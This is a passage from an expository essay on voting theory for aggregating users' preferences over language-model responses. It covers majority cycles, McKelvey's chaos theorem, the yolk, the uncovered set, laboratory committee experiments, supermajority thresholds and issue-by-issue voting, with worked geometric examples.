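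The next step does the same with the line AC, and the one after that with BC. The table gives squared distances again.

| Response | A | B | C | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.33) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 | |
| (2, −1.2) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 27.0 | A and B |
| (−2.1, 0.85) | 5.1 | 37.9 | 26.7 | A and C |
| (6.9, 5.3) | 75.7 | 36.5 | 25.7 | B and C |

Each new response beats the one before it by two votes to one. Yet all three users are much further from the last response than from the first, so all three would vote to go back. Economists call the last response Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other response is better for everybody. A reward model that matched all three majority votes would have to score the last response, (6.9, 5.3), above the first, (2, 1.33), even though every user prefers the first.

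The path works because each majority gains a little while the remaining user loses a lot. In the first step, the response's distance from both A and B falls from 2.40 to 2.33 units, while its distance from C rises from 2.67 to 5.20.

The triangle is one case of a general result. Feld and colleagues prove that if every response loses to some other response, then every response loses to one that is further from the centre. The argument for an odd number of users in the plane is as follows.

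1. Since no point lies on all the median lines, and no two of them are parallel, some three median lines form a triangle. Let $c$ be the centre of the circle that fits inside it, and let $\rho$ be the radius of that circle.
2. Take any response $x$. The three lines cannot all separate $x$ from $c$, so $x$ and $c$ are on the same side of at least one of them. Call that line $M$.
3. Reflect $x$ in $M$ to get $x^*$. For any response $y$ strictly between $x$ and $x^*$, the midpoint of $x$ and $y$ comes before $M$, so $M$ is on $y$'s side and $y$ beats $x$.
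4. Because $c$ is on the same side of $M$ as $x$, it is closer to $x$ than to $x^*$. A response $y$ close enough to $x^*$ is therefore further from $c$ than $x$ is, and it still beats $x$.

A little more geometry shows that the steps don't shrink to nothing. If $x$ is at distance $h$ from $M$, then

$$|c - x^*|^2 = |c - x|^2 + 4h\rho.$$

We can always choose $M$ so that $h$ is at least $\rho$. If we count the distance from $x$ to a line as negative when the line separates $x$ from $c$, then the sum of the three distances, each multiplied by the length of the triangle's side on that line, is the same for every $x$. At $c$ all three distances equal $\rho$, so at any other point at least one of them must be $\rho$ or more. Each step can therefore increase the squared distance from $c$ by nearly $4\rho^2$ or more, so the distance can grow without limit. In the running example $\rho$ is about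 1.24, and the four responses on the path are 0.1, 2.4, 4.1 and 6.4 units from $c$.

Once majority votes can lead outwards without limit, they can lead from any response $x$ to any target response $t$. The path goes outwards from $x$ until it reaches a response so remote that every user is closer to $t$. A vote between that response and $t$ is then unanimous for $t$. The same method leads from $t$ back to $x$, so any two responses belong to a common majority cycle.

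The argument also works in higher dimensions, where $d+1$ flat surfaces replace the three median lines in $d$ dimensions. It doesn't show how many votes a path needs. That number depends on how close the median lines come to meeting at a single point, which political scientists measure with a circle called the yolk.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

Richard McKelvey showed in a 1976 paper that, when voters have Euclidean preferences and every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

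Majority cycles can arise even when people's indifference curves are not perfectly circular. The theorem in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) requires only that each person's preferences have a continuous numerical representation and that no two people rank all the options in any small region identically. We should then expect virtually all points to belong to the same majority cycle, with exceptions only under extremely restrictive conditions.

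The 1979 theorem also undermines one way of coping with cycles, which is to treat all the responses in a cycle as tied and choose among those that no response outside the cycle beats. This rule works well if the cycle involves three drafts out of fifty. If the cycle covers the whole space, the rule permits every response, including ones that all users dislike.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which people often confuse with McKelvey's, concerns paths that move continuously through the space with majority support at every point, whereas McKelvey's paths must jump. Schofield's theorem assumes smooth preferences, which vary without jumps or kinks as the response changes. As Miller explains, the majority behind a move towards a median line has no reason to continue once the path reaches that line. In two dimensions, this essentially confines continuous paths to the responses that are not Pareto-dominated,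 which in the running example are those in the triangle ABC. The votes could reach (6.9, 5.3) only because each step jumped over a median line.

Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, states that smooth preferences almost never allow an unbeaten point once there are at least two dimensions for an odd number of voters, or three for an even number. The same paper states that with one dimension more than this minimum, majority paths connect all the points within each of a finite number of regions, and with two more than the minimum, they connect the whole space.

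Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that the proofs behind these critical dimensions were incorrect. Part of the difficulty was defining "almost never". Ideal points are positions in ordinary space, where zero volume has a clear meaning. Greinecker explains that the collection of all possible utility functions has no comparable notion of volume, so researchers had to use a more abstract definition, and the first results based on it were wrong.

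Saari later found the exact dimensions. For simple majorities they match Schofield's, and the differences arise only under rules that require a larger majority. Banks's objection doesn't affect the reflection argument for Euclidean preferences, because that argument needs only elementary geometry.

### Possible paths and actual votes

McKelvey concluded from the 1976 theorem that someone who controls the agenda, meaning the list and order of the pairwise votes, could in principle lead a group to any outcome. In the running example, an agenda setter who wanted (6.9, 5.3) could get the three users to adopt it in three votes.

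This is a claim about which paths exist. The theorem doesn't predict that anybody will propose these responses in this order. Feld and colleagues list what the agenda setter would need:

- full knowledge of everyone's preferences;
- voters who act on very small differences;
- voters who support whichever option they like better in each vote, without regard to what comes next;
- freedom to choose the order of the votes;
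- freedom to make as many proposals as necessary, however different they are from one another.

The outcome depends heavily on the order of the votes. Many parliaments put the existing policy in the last vote. If the users followed that rule, (6.9, 5.3) would have to face (2, 1.33) directly and would lose by three votes to none.

Small differences are a particular problem if people choose probabilistically, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier example of a spatial reward model. Users A and B would then each pick (2, −1.2) over (2, 1.33) only 58% of the time, and C would almost never pick it, so the proposal would win a single majority vote about a third of the time. All three steps would succeed in a row about 7% of the time. McKelvey's theorem counts A and B as certain supporters because it considers only which response each of them prefers.

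Voters who think ahead can still end up with the agenda setter's favourite option. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies a setter who proposes options from a finite list one at a time and can respond to each result, while voters anticipate later proposals. The setter gets their favourite option in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if two conditions hold. There must be enough rounds (one fewer than the number of options is sufficient), and for every option except the favourite, there must be an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer.

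The three drafts from the start of the example satisfy the second condition if user B controls the agenda. B likes $y$ best, then $z$, then $x$. Suppose the current response is $x$ and two rounds remain.

If $x$ survives the first round, B will propose $z$ in the second, and $z$ will beat $x$ with the votes of B and C. User A, who likes $z$ least, can foresee this. So if B proposes $y$ in the first round, A votes for it, although $x$ is A's favourite. B gets $y$, a draft that would lose to $x$ by two votes to one in a single, final vote between them.

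Even when no option is unbeaten, outcomes under majority rule aren't random, because they also depend on the rules under which people make proposals and vote. Fiorina and Shepsle reject the conclusion, which some political scientists drew from the theorems, that anything can happen under majority rule and that politics therefore has no regularities to explain. A developer sets proposal and voting rules too, at least by deciding which pairs of responses annotators compare.

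## How much instability should a large population of users produce?

McKelvey's theorem applies both to three users in a triangle and to 10,001 users who lie almost symmetrically around a centre. But the two cases can differ greatly in how many votes it takes to reach a remote response, and in the size of the region where a series of votes is likely to end up. Both depend on how close the median lines come to meeting at a single point.

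### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. In more than two dimensions, it is the smallest ball that touches or crosses every median hyperplane. If its radius $r$ is zero, every median line passes through its centre $c$, and $c$ is the Condorcet winner when the number of users is odd.

For users A, B and C at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4), the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle ABC. Its radius is twice the triangle's area divided by its perimeter, or 16/12.94 ≈ 1.24, and its centre is (2, 1.24). The three sides are median lines, and every other point is more than 1.24 from at least one of them, so no smaller circle can meet all three. Any other median line passes through one corner and between the other two users, so it crosses the inscribed circle, which touches both sides of the angle at that corner.

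The yolk can be much smaller than this. In the earlier example of five users, (0, 0) was a Condorcet winner until the central user moved from there to (0.2, 0), which left no winner. The new arrangement still comes very close to having one, because its yolk has a radius of only 0.10, although the users' ideal points are up to 4 units apart.

### How far one vote can lead

Suppose $y$ beats $x$ in a majority vote, and let $M$ be the median line perpendicular to the segment $xy$. Since $y$ wins, $M$ is at least halfway from $x$ to $y$, so $y$ is no further from $x$ than $x^*$, the mirror image of $x$ in $M$.

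Now reflect the yolk's centre in $M$ as well, to get $c^*$. Reflection preserves distances, so $c$ is as far from $x^*$ as $c^*$ is from $x$. The line $M$ passes within $r$ of $c$, so $c$ and $c^*$ are at most $2r$ apart. Therefore

$$|c - x^*| = |c^* - x| \le |c - x| + 2r.$$

The same limit applies to every point between $x$ and $x^*$, so $y$ can be at most $2r$ further from $c$ than $x$ is. Equivalently, $x$ beats every response that is more than $2r$ further from $c$ than $x$ is. A series of $k$ votes can move the outcome at most $2kr$ further from $c$.

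In the triangle, $2r$ is 2.47. The path that led to a response all three users disliked came close to this limit.

| Response | Distance from $c$ | Greatest distance possible by then |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.33) | 0.1 | |
| (2, −1.2) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| (−2.1, 0.85) | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| (6.9, 5.3) | 6.4 | 7.5 |

Nobody could have reached (6.9, 5.3) in two votes. For the five users with a yolk of radius 0.10, moving 5 units from the centre would take more than 25 votes, each on a carefully chosen proposal.

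Moving inwards is much easier. Any response more than $2r$ from $c$ loses directly to $c$, and Feld and colleagues prove that any response closer to the centre can replace the current one in two votes. An agenda setter who wants a response far from the centre therefore has to overcome majority voting's strong tendency to move inwards.

The fastest outward paths also need huge jumps from one side of the space to the other. Suppose instead that each new response can differ from the current one by at most $s$. The reflection formula from the proof of McKelvey's theorem then limits the distance after one vote, $D$, in terms of the distance before it, $d$:

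$$D^2 \le d^2 + 2rs.$$

Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6.

| Distance from $c$ before the vote | Greatest distance after it | Outward movement, as a share of $2r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.58 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 29% |
| 30 | 30.20 | 10% |

Going from a distance of 2 to a distance of 30 takes at least 14 votes without the step limit and at least 75 with it. A developer who adjusts a default in small steps and keeps each change that a majority prefers would face the same kind of limit.

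### The uncovered set

Response $x$ covers response $y$ if $x$ beats $y$ and everything that $y$ beats. The uncovered set contains the responses that no other response covers. Each of them beats every other response directly or through one intermediate response.

None of the three drafts in the earlier cycle covers another. Draft $x$ beats $y$, for example, but $y$ beats $z$ and $x$ doesn't. If someone adds a draft at (6.9, 5.3) to the menu, every user prefers each of the original three to it, so all three cover it.

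The yolk limits how far an uncovered response can be from $c$. If $y$ is more than $4r$ further from $c$ than $x$ is, then $x$ beats $y$. Anything that $y$ beats is at most $2r$ closer to $c$ than $y$ is, so it is still more than $2r$ further from $c$ than $x$ is, and $x$ beats it too. Therefore $x$ covers $y$. Taking $x = c$ shows that every uncovered response is within $4r$ of $c$.

This limit is useless for the triangle, because a circle of radius 4.94 around $c$ contains the whole triangle. Bianco, Kam and colleagues also point out in *The uncovered set and its applications* that the uncovered set never includes Pareto-dominated responses anyway. But for the five users, the limit puts the uncovered set within 0.4 units of the centre.

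Competition tends to keep outcomes inside the uncovered set. Suppose two developers each offer one response, and each user chooses the one they prefer. If $x$ covers $y$, a developer has no reason to offer $y$, because $x$ beats $y$ and every response that $y$ beats. In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), McKelvey showed that equilibrium outcomes belong to the uncovered set under three institutions, including competition between two candidates and cooperation in small committees.

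Voters who think ahead impose a similar limit on an agenda setter. Feld and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast for a setter who must announce the whole agenda before voting begins. If voters anticipate the later votes, the final outcome must beat either the original response or another response that beats the original. The final outcome can therefore be at most $4r$ further from the centre than the original response, however long the agenda is.

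The advance announcement is essential, because a setter who can respond to each result may still get their favourite option, as user B did earlier. A developer who chooses the next comparison after seeing the last result has this freedom, though annotators who judge one pair at a time are unlikely to think ahead.

### As the population grows

All these limits are tight only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of users. Whether the yolk shrinks as more users arrive depends on how they are distributed.

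A distribution is centred if it has a point $z$ such that, for every line that misses $z$, less than half the population lies on the far side. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over a rectangle or an ellipse are centred. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proves that if users are a random sample from a centred distribution in any number of dimensions, their yolk's radius tends to zero and its centre tends to $z$ as the sample grows.

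The median of $n$ draws from a normal distribution typically misses the true centre by about $1.25/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. With 10,000 users, this error is about 0.0125 standard deviations in any one direction. In two dimensions, the median lines should therefore all pass within a few hundredths of a standard deviation of the centre. If $r$ is 0.03, moving from the centre to a response two standard deviations away takes at least 34 votes.

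A larger population doesn't make an exactly unbeaten response more likely. *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) derives an upper limit on the probability of such a response for an even number of users in the plane, which comes to about 3% for 12 users and less than 0.1% for 20. As a centred population grows, it becomes almost certain to have no unbeaten response, but this also matters less.

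When users form clusters, adding more of them may not shrink the yolk. Suppose 3,000 users are divided equally among the three corners of the triangle ABC. A line with two clusters on one side has two-thirds of the users there, so it can't be a median line, and the median lines are the same as for three users. The yolk still has a radius of 1.24, as it would with three million users. The same is true of unequal clusters, as long as each contains fewer than half the users. Slight variation within each cluster would barely change the yolk.

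Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988) show in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* that three clusters are the worst case in two dimensions. The yolk's radius is never more than half the radius of a circle containing all the ideal points, and it reaches half only if the users occupy the corners of an equilateral triangle. The triangle ABC is nearly equilateral, so its yolk's radius is close to the maximum of 1.25, which is half the radius of the smallest circle containing the three users (2.5).

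Users between the clusters help reduce instability. Adding two users cannot enlarge the yolk if the line segment between them passes through it, and adding many such pairs will usually shrink it. This is a weaker version of Plott's symmetry condition, since the users in each pair need to be only roughly opposite each other.

A developer could compute the yolk from learned ideal points, but a common shortcut can underestimate its radius. The shortcut checks only the median lines that pass through at least two ideal points (or, in $d$ dimensions, median hyperplanes through at least $d$ of them). Hu and Bailey (2024) prove that for an odd number of users in the plane, the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's estimate. In three or more dimensions, or with an even number of users in the plane, the estimate can be close to zero when the true yolk is large. The shortcut becomes reliable for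 large populations in few dimensions, but a developer with a small panel of annotators and a many-dimensional map could badly underestimate the instability.

### When users ignore small improvements

Gordon Tullock objected in 1967 that real voters would regard tiny improvements as hairsplitting and vote to adjourn. Tovey formalized this objection as a theorem in *The Instability of Instability* (1991).

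In one of Tovey's models, a user supports a new response only if it is at least $\varepsilon$ closer to their ideal point than the current one. If users are a random sample from a centred distribution, then for any positive $\varepsilon$, the probability that some response is unbeaten tends to 1 as the population grows. When the current response is at the centre of the distribution, no more than about half the users are closer to any given challenger. Some of those users are nearly indifferent and don't meet the threshold, so the challenger falls clearly short of a majority.

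Tovey proves the same result for several other small changes:

- nobody may propose a response less than $\varepsilon$ from the current one;
- the current response has a fixed share of guaranteed supporters;
- users can judge distance only in discrete steps;
- the possible responses form a grid.

If the distribution isn't centred, the friction has to be large compared with the yolk. The yolk's centre $c$ is unbeaten if users ignore improvements smaller than some $\varepsilon$ greater than the yolk's radius $r$. Any user who would switch from $c$ to a challenger must lie beyond a line that is perpendicular to the direction of the challenger and at least $\varepsilon$ from $c$. The median line parallel to it is within $r$ of $c$, so fewer than half the users lie beyond the more distant line.

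This condition is sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. In the triangle, it requires a threshold above 1.24, nearly a third of the distance from A to B, but 0.36 is enough. Users A and B are each 2.35 from the yolk's centre and 4 from each other, so no response can be more than 0.35 closer to both of them than the centre is. For the other two pairs, the limit is even smaller.

Friction can also protect responses that ought to change. Feld and Grofman (1996), in *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"*, study a rule that each new response must differ from the current one by at least $m$. If $m$ is greater than $2r$, no permitted challenger can beat a response within $m/2 - r$ of the centre, while every response more than $m/2 + r$ from it loses to some permitted challenger. For a population with a Condorcet winner, $r$ is zero, so the rule prevents any response within $m/2$ of the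 winner from being replaced, and the population can be left with a response other than the best-supported one.

Tovey's threshold model assumes that undecided users keep what they have. For language models, this is most plausible when existing users have grown used to a default and are deciding whether to switch, because switching may be a burden. It is much less plausible when an annotator compares two anonymous drafts. The annotator doesn't know which is the current response, so they have no reason to favour it if they can't tell the drafts apart.

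### Finite menus

A developer usually chooses among a limited number of drafts, which makes a Condorcet winner much more likely. A draft that is more than $2r$ closer to the yolk's centre than every other draft beats all of them. If $r$ is 0.03, the draft nearest the centre can lose only to a draft at most 0.06 further out.

The three drafts in the earlier cycle were 1.52, 1.59 and 1.83 from the centre of the triangle's yolk. These distances differ by far less than 2.47, so the yolk did not guarantee a winner.

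Feld, Grofman and Miller describe simulations from 1978 by John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen, who drew voters' positions on each dimension from a normal distribution. With a small set of alternatives, a Condorcet winner existed in all or nearly all cases. We would expect this if the yolk is small, but the simulations don't show how often winners exist when users form clusters.

A very large menu is closer to the continuous case. If a model generates a thousand similar drafts, many may be less than $2r$ farther from the yolk's center than the nearest draft, and some may form a cycle. But if the yolk is small, any draft that can beat the nearest one is almost as close to the center.

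### Many dimensions

Learned preference spaces can have many dimensions, and in the worst case, more dimensions allow a larger yolk. Feld, Grofman and Miller prove that the interior of the yolk can contain at most about a quarter of the ideal points in two dimensions. This limit rises to 40% in five dimensions and approaches half as the number of dimensions grows.

Random populations are much more stable. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) studies voters who don't always prefer the closer alternative. In one version, considering a new alternative takes effort, so a voter switches only if it reduces the distance to their ideal point by at least a fixed percentage. Requiring a reduction of just over 29% guarantees an unbeaten response for any set of ideal points in any number of dimensions.

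Much smaller percentages are enough if the ideal points are random points on a sphere. Crès and Tvede simulated the two-dimensional case, where the sphere is a circle, to find how much friction makes the average of the ideal points unbeaten. Converted into percentages, their results average about 5% for 50 voters and 1% for 300. As the number of dimensions tends to infinity, the required friction falls to about 0.5% for 100 voters and 0.05% for 1,000.

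Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Suppose 100 users have ideal points that are each 1 unit from the origin, in perpendicular directions. Each ideal point is then 0.995 from the average of all 100. If a majority of 51 users moves the response from that average to the average of their own ideal points, each of them is still 0.990 from it. A majority can always find a response its members prefer, but the improvement is tiny.

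Many users can be dissatisfied with a response that is stable in this sense. The average leaves everybody almost a full unit from their ideal point, and no majority can find a response that is much better for all its members. These users would therefore gain a great deal from personalisation but very little from another vote.

### What happens in laboratory committees

Laboratory experiments can test whether real groups' decisions wander as the chaos theorems allow. Researchers give each participant an ideal point on a plane and pay them more the closer the group's decision is to it.

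Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran a classic version in 1978. Bianco and colleagues later calculated the uncovered set for a series of these experiments that had no Condorcet winner, and 12 of the 15 decisions lay inside it. They also ran 103 sessions with new arrangements of ideal points.

| Group size | Decisions in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5, first arrangement | 28 of 28 | 28 |
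| 5, second arrangement | 17 of 28 | 21 |
| 35, first arrangement | 10 of 25 | 16 |
| 35, second arrangement | 10 of 22 | 13 |

These results give mixed support for the uncovered set, although Bianco and colleagues regard the support as strong. The perfect score is weak evidence because the uncovered set in that arrangement contained 64% of the responses that were not Pareto-dominated. It contained only 18% in the second five-person arrangement, so 17 hits out of 28 is stronger evidence. In the larger groups, more than half the decisions fell outside the uncovered set. The evidence against chaos is much clearer, since only 2 of the 103 groups chose a Pareto-dominated point.

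An experiment at the University of Cologne in 2012–13 looked at repeated decisions, which are a better test of instability. Its 240 participants were split into 48 committees of five, and each committee made 20 decisions in a space of 200 by 150 units. In every round, a computer picked a random member, who could keep the current point or propose another, and the committee then voted on any proposal. Everyone could see how much each option would pay every member.

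Some committees had a Condorcet winner, while in others, moving one member's ideal point by about 15 units removed it. The experiment also varied the distance between members' ideal points. The positions of these points determine the yolk radii in the table.

| Ideal points | Condorcet winner | Yolk radius | Average movement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Yes | 0 | 6.0 |
| Close together | No | 6.5 | 9.4 |
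| Far apart | Yes | 0 | 24.9 |
| Far apart | No | 7.3 | 27.5 |

Removing the winner made little difference. The increase from 6.0 to 9.4 was on the edge of statistical significance ($p = 0.055$), and the increase from 24.9 to 27.5 could easily be chance ($p = 0.69$). With only 12 committees in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Spreading the members further apart had a much larger effect, although it hardly changed the size of the yolk.

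The committees with a Condorcet winner also failed to settle on it. They chose it in 35 of 240 rounds when members were close together and in 55 of 240 when members were far apart. Of the 15 committees that found the winner, 12 later left it, which should be impossible if everyone votes for the closer option.

Concern for other members is a likely explanation. In a quarter of all decisions, the proposer suggested a point that would pay them less than the current one, and committees were more likely to accept proposals that raised the lowest payment. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, argues that earlier tests of the uncovered set also relied on an incomplete model of how people behave.

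An annotator comparing two drafts usually knows nothing about how well they suit other users. Annotators' choices should therefore follow their own preferences more closely than the committee members' votes did in the laboratory, so distances on the map should predict majority votes better among annotators than they did among the committee members.

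## Can a larger required majority, or a separate vote on each dimension, restore stability?

Majority votes are fairly stable in a large population whose preferences are spread evenly around a centre. A developer without such a population can seek stability by changing the voting rule. The developer can require more than a bare majority for any change, as constitutions often do, or hold a separate vote on each issue, as legislatures often do. Either rule can guarantee a response that no permitted change defeats, but the result then depends on where the process starts or on how the developer divides up the issues.

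### Requiring a larger majority

With users A, B and C at the corners of the triangle, two of them can always agree to replace the current response. If a change required all three votes, no response inside the triangle could be replaced, because any change would leave at least one user worse off.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found how large the required majority must be to guarantee an unbeaten response. Suppose the available responses fill a bounded, convex region of $d$ dimensions (one without holes or dents), and users' preferences are continuous and convex, as Euclidean preferences are. Then every possible population has an unbeaten response if and only if a change needs the votes of more than $d/(d+1)$ of the users. This threshold is one-half on a line, which agrees with Black's theorem, and two-thirds in the plane.

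For Euclidean preferences in the plane, a short argument shows where the two-thirds comes from.

1. Take every group that contains more than two-thirds of the users, and draw the smallest convex shape around each group's ideal points.
2. Any three of these groups have a member in common, because each leaves out less than a third of the users.
3. By a theorem of Eduard Helly, if every three of a finite collection of convex shapes in the plane share a point, then all of them do. Call the shared point $c$.
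4. If more than two-thirds of the users preferred some response $y$ to $c$, their ideal points would all lie on $y$'s side of the perpendicular bisector between $y$ and $c$. The shape around them would then miss $c$, which is impossible.

In $d$ dimensions, the argument uses $d+1$ groups instead of three. Geometers call $c$ a centrepoint, and *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) connects it to voting: for any challenger, at least $1/(d+1)$ of the voters will not prefer the challenger to $c$.

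A lower required majority can fail to restore stability. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes Greenberg's worst case, in which the ideal points of $d+1$ users are the corners of a simplex, the $d$-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. For any response inside the simplex, all the users but one prefer the point nearest to it on the face that joins their ideal points.

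The majority needed to guarantee stability becomes very large as dimensions are added. A change would need more than 94.1% of the votes in 16 dimensions and more than 98.5% in 64, which means 99 votes if there are 100 users.

Greenberg shows that with a finite menu of $T$ alternatives and no restriction on how people rank them, the required majority must exceed $(T-1)/T$ to guarantee stability. In the cycle over the contract clause, each of the three answers lost to another that received exactly two-thirds of the votes. If a change needed seven votes, all three answers would be unbeaten.

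The required majority depends only on the number of dimensions along which the available responses vary. A map may have 64 coordinates while a developer's drafts differ along only two of them, and a two-thirds majority is then enough. Crès and Ünver start with the worst case, in which users sit at the corners of a simplex in $n$ dimensions, and let the alternatives vary only within a randomly chosen subspace of fixed, smaller dimension. They show that as $n$ grows, the average of the users' ideal points almost surely becomes unbeaten under simple majority rule. This result depends heavily on the subspace being random, though, and a developer is likely to produce drafts that differ in exactly the respects users disagree about.

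### When 64% is enough

Greenberg's threshold has to work for every population of voters. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, restrict the population instead and show that the mean voter's ideal point is unbeatable, in any number of dimensions, if a proposal needs 64% of the vote to replace it. This generalises their 1988 result, which Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, summarise as applying to a continuous distribution of voters with a log-concave density.

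A density $f$ is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. In particular, if $m$ is the midpoint between two positions $x$ and $y$, then

$$f(m) \ge \sqrt{f(x)\,f(y)}.$$

So the density of users halfway between any two positions must be at least the geometric mean of the densities at those positions. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over a convex region satisfy this condition.

To see why 64% is enough, pick any direction and let $F(t)$ be the share of users whose position along it is at most $t$. A theorem by András Prékopa implies that $\log F$ is concave when the density is log-concave. Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues (2025), in *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures*, then need only one more step. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so $\log F$ at the mean position is at least the average of $\log F(t)$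 over all users. For a random user, $F(t)$ is just their percentile, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average logarithm of such a number is −1. Therefore

$$F(\text{mean}) \ge e^{-1} \approx 36.8\%.$$

Every line through the mean (or hyperplane, in higher dimensions) has at least 36.8% of users on each side. The users who prefer a challenger to the mean all lie on the challenger's side of a line between the two. They therefore make up at most 63.2% of users, which is why a required majority of 64% is enough to keep the mean from being defeated.

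If users are spread uniformly over a convex region, an inequality by Branko Grünbaum gives a tighter limit. At least $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the region lies on each side of any hyperplane through its mean, so a response challenging the mean can win at most $1-(d/(d+1))^d$ of the votes.

| Dimensions | Any population | Uniform over a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
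| 16 | 94.1% | 62.1% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 62.9% |

The right-hand column never exceeds 63.2%. Other log-concave populations can require a slightly larger majority than the column shows. For example, when the density is itself concave, Fradelizi and colleagues' formula gives 57.8% in two dimensions.

Cones are the worst case for Grünbaum's inequality, and in the plane a cone is a triangle. Suppose users are spread evenly over triangle ABC. Their mean is at (2, 1.33), a third of the way up from side AB to C. The part of the triangle above the mean is a copy of the whole at two-thirds of the height, so it contains four-ninths of the users, and the other five-ninths are below. A response at (2, 1.2) would win about 53% of the votes against the mean, enough to beat it under simple majority rule but not under a 5/9 requirement.

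If all the users are instead at the corners, with 1,000 at each, the mean is still (2, 1.33). But a response at (2, −1.2) beats it with two-thirds of the votes, so a 64% requirement no longer protects the mean. Log-concavity fails because there are no users between the corners. Spreading the users slightly around each corner would not fix this, since there would still be far too few halfway between clusters.

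Clustering doesn't always raise the majority needed for stability. Miller looked at 435 voters in the plane, the size of the US House of Representatives. A requirement of 230 votes, or 53%, was enough for an unbeaten point to exist, whether the voters formed a single cloud or two clusters of almost equal size. Two clusters differ mainly along one line, so the population behaves much as it would in one dimension. Three or more groups that disagree in different ways are a bigger concern for a developer.

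### The advantage of the current response

A larger required majority leaves more responses unbeaten, and the vote cannot choose between them. For the five users on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, only 0.3 is unbeaten under simple majority rule. If a change needs four votes, every response from 0.1 to 0.8 is unbeaten. A default at 0.8 would then stay in place even though three of the five users want something lower.

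The same happens in more dimensions. Suppose users are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every direction. Any line through the mean splits them in half, so no response can beat the mean if the required majority is above 50%. With a 64% requirement, responses within about 0.36 standard deviations of the mean can't be beaten either. With Greenberg's 94.1% requirement for 16 dimensions, that distance grows to about 1.6 standard deviations. Miller warns that a large set of unbeaten points makes a rule unresponsive when preferences change, which can lead to gridlock.

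Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem is therefore less useful for choosing a response than its title suggests. Once the mean is the current response, no alternative can win the required majority against it, but the same is true of responses close to the mean, and the theorem doesn't show that a sequence of votes would reach the mean. A larger required majority favours the current response, which for a language model is whatever the developer released first. I would accept that advantage for a rule that users rely on and that is disruptive to change, but it is hard to justify for an early default that nobody chose carefully.

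A 64% majority requirement can also fail to settle the choice when there is no current response to keep. If 55% of annotators prefer one new draft to another, neither draft has enough support to be chosen.

### Voting on one dimension at a time

Another way to block majority cycles is to limit what each vote can change. In 1972 Gerald Kramer observed that many institutions vote issue by issue, and proved that this can produce an equilibrium even when no Condorcet winner exists (recounted in Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019, *Voting on multiple issues*). In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle argued that legislatures get stability from dividing decisions among committees with separate jurisdictions. Political scientists call the result a structure-induced equilibrium because it depends on the institution's rules as well as on preferences.

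The simplest version needs separable preferences, under which the level of formality a user prefers doesn't depend on how detailed the response is. Euclidean preferences are separable along perpendicular axes because

$$|a - x|^2 = (a_1 - x_1)^2 + (a_2 - x_2)^2,$$

and changing $x_2$ has no effect on which $x_1$ is best. Each vote is then a vote on a line with single-peaked preferences, and Black's theorem gives the median. Together, the results form the coordinatewise median, whose every coordinate is the median of the users' coordinates.

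For A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (2, 4), the median detail is 2 and the median formality is 0, so separate votes on each dimension select (2, 0). No majority wants to change only its detail or only its formality. But A and C would both prefer (0.4, 0.8), which changes both at once, so (2, 0) is stable only because separate votes don't allow that proposal.

Legislatures enforce such limits with germaneness rules, which require an amendment to stick to the issue under debate. A developer could do the same by asking annotators to compare only drafts that differ in a single respect. This is hard with text, because making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer and often more formal.

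### Turning the axes

The developer could also have the three users vote on the sum of detail and formality, and then on detail minus formality. The sums are 0 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, with a median of 4. The differences are 0, 4 and −2, with a median of 0. The outcome changes to (2, 2), the response with those two medians, even though the users' preferences are the same.

Voting on the sum and the difference amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. Other angles give other results.

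| Axes turned by | Result | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 30° | (3, 1.73) | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| 45° | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 2.00 | 3.46 | 2.48 |

User B wants the developer to rotate the axes by 30 degrees, while user A would much prefer 60. Whoever defines the issues therefore has some, but not all, of the power that an agenda setter has under ordinary majority rule. With an odd number of users in the plane, the coordinatewise median is never Pareto-dominated, whatever the angle, so nobody can choose axes that lead to a response every user likes less than some alternative.

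In a legislature the issues at least have names and histories. The axes of a learned preference space may have neither. If $R$ is any rotation, then

$$|Ra_i - Rf(x)| = |a_i - f(x)|.$$

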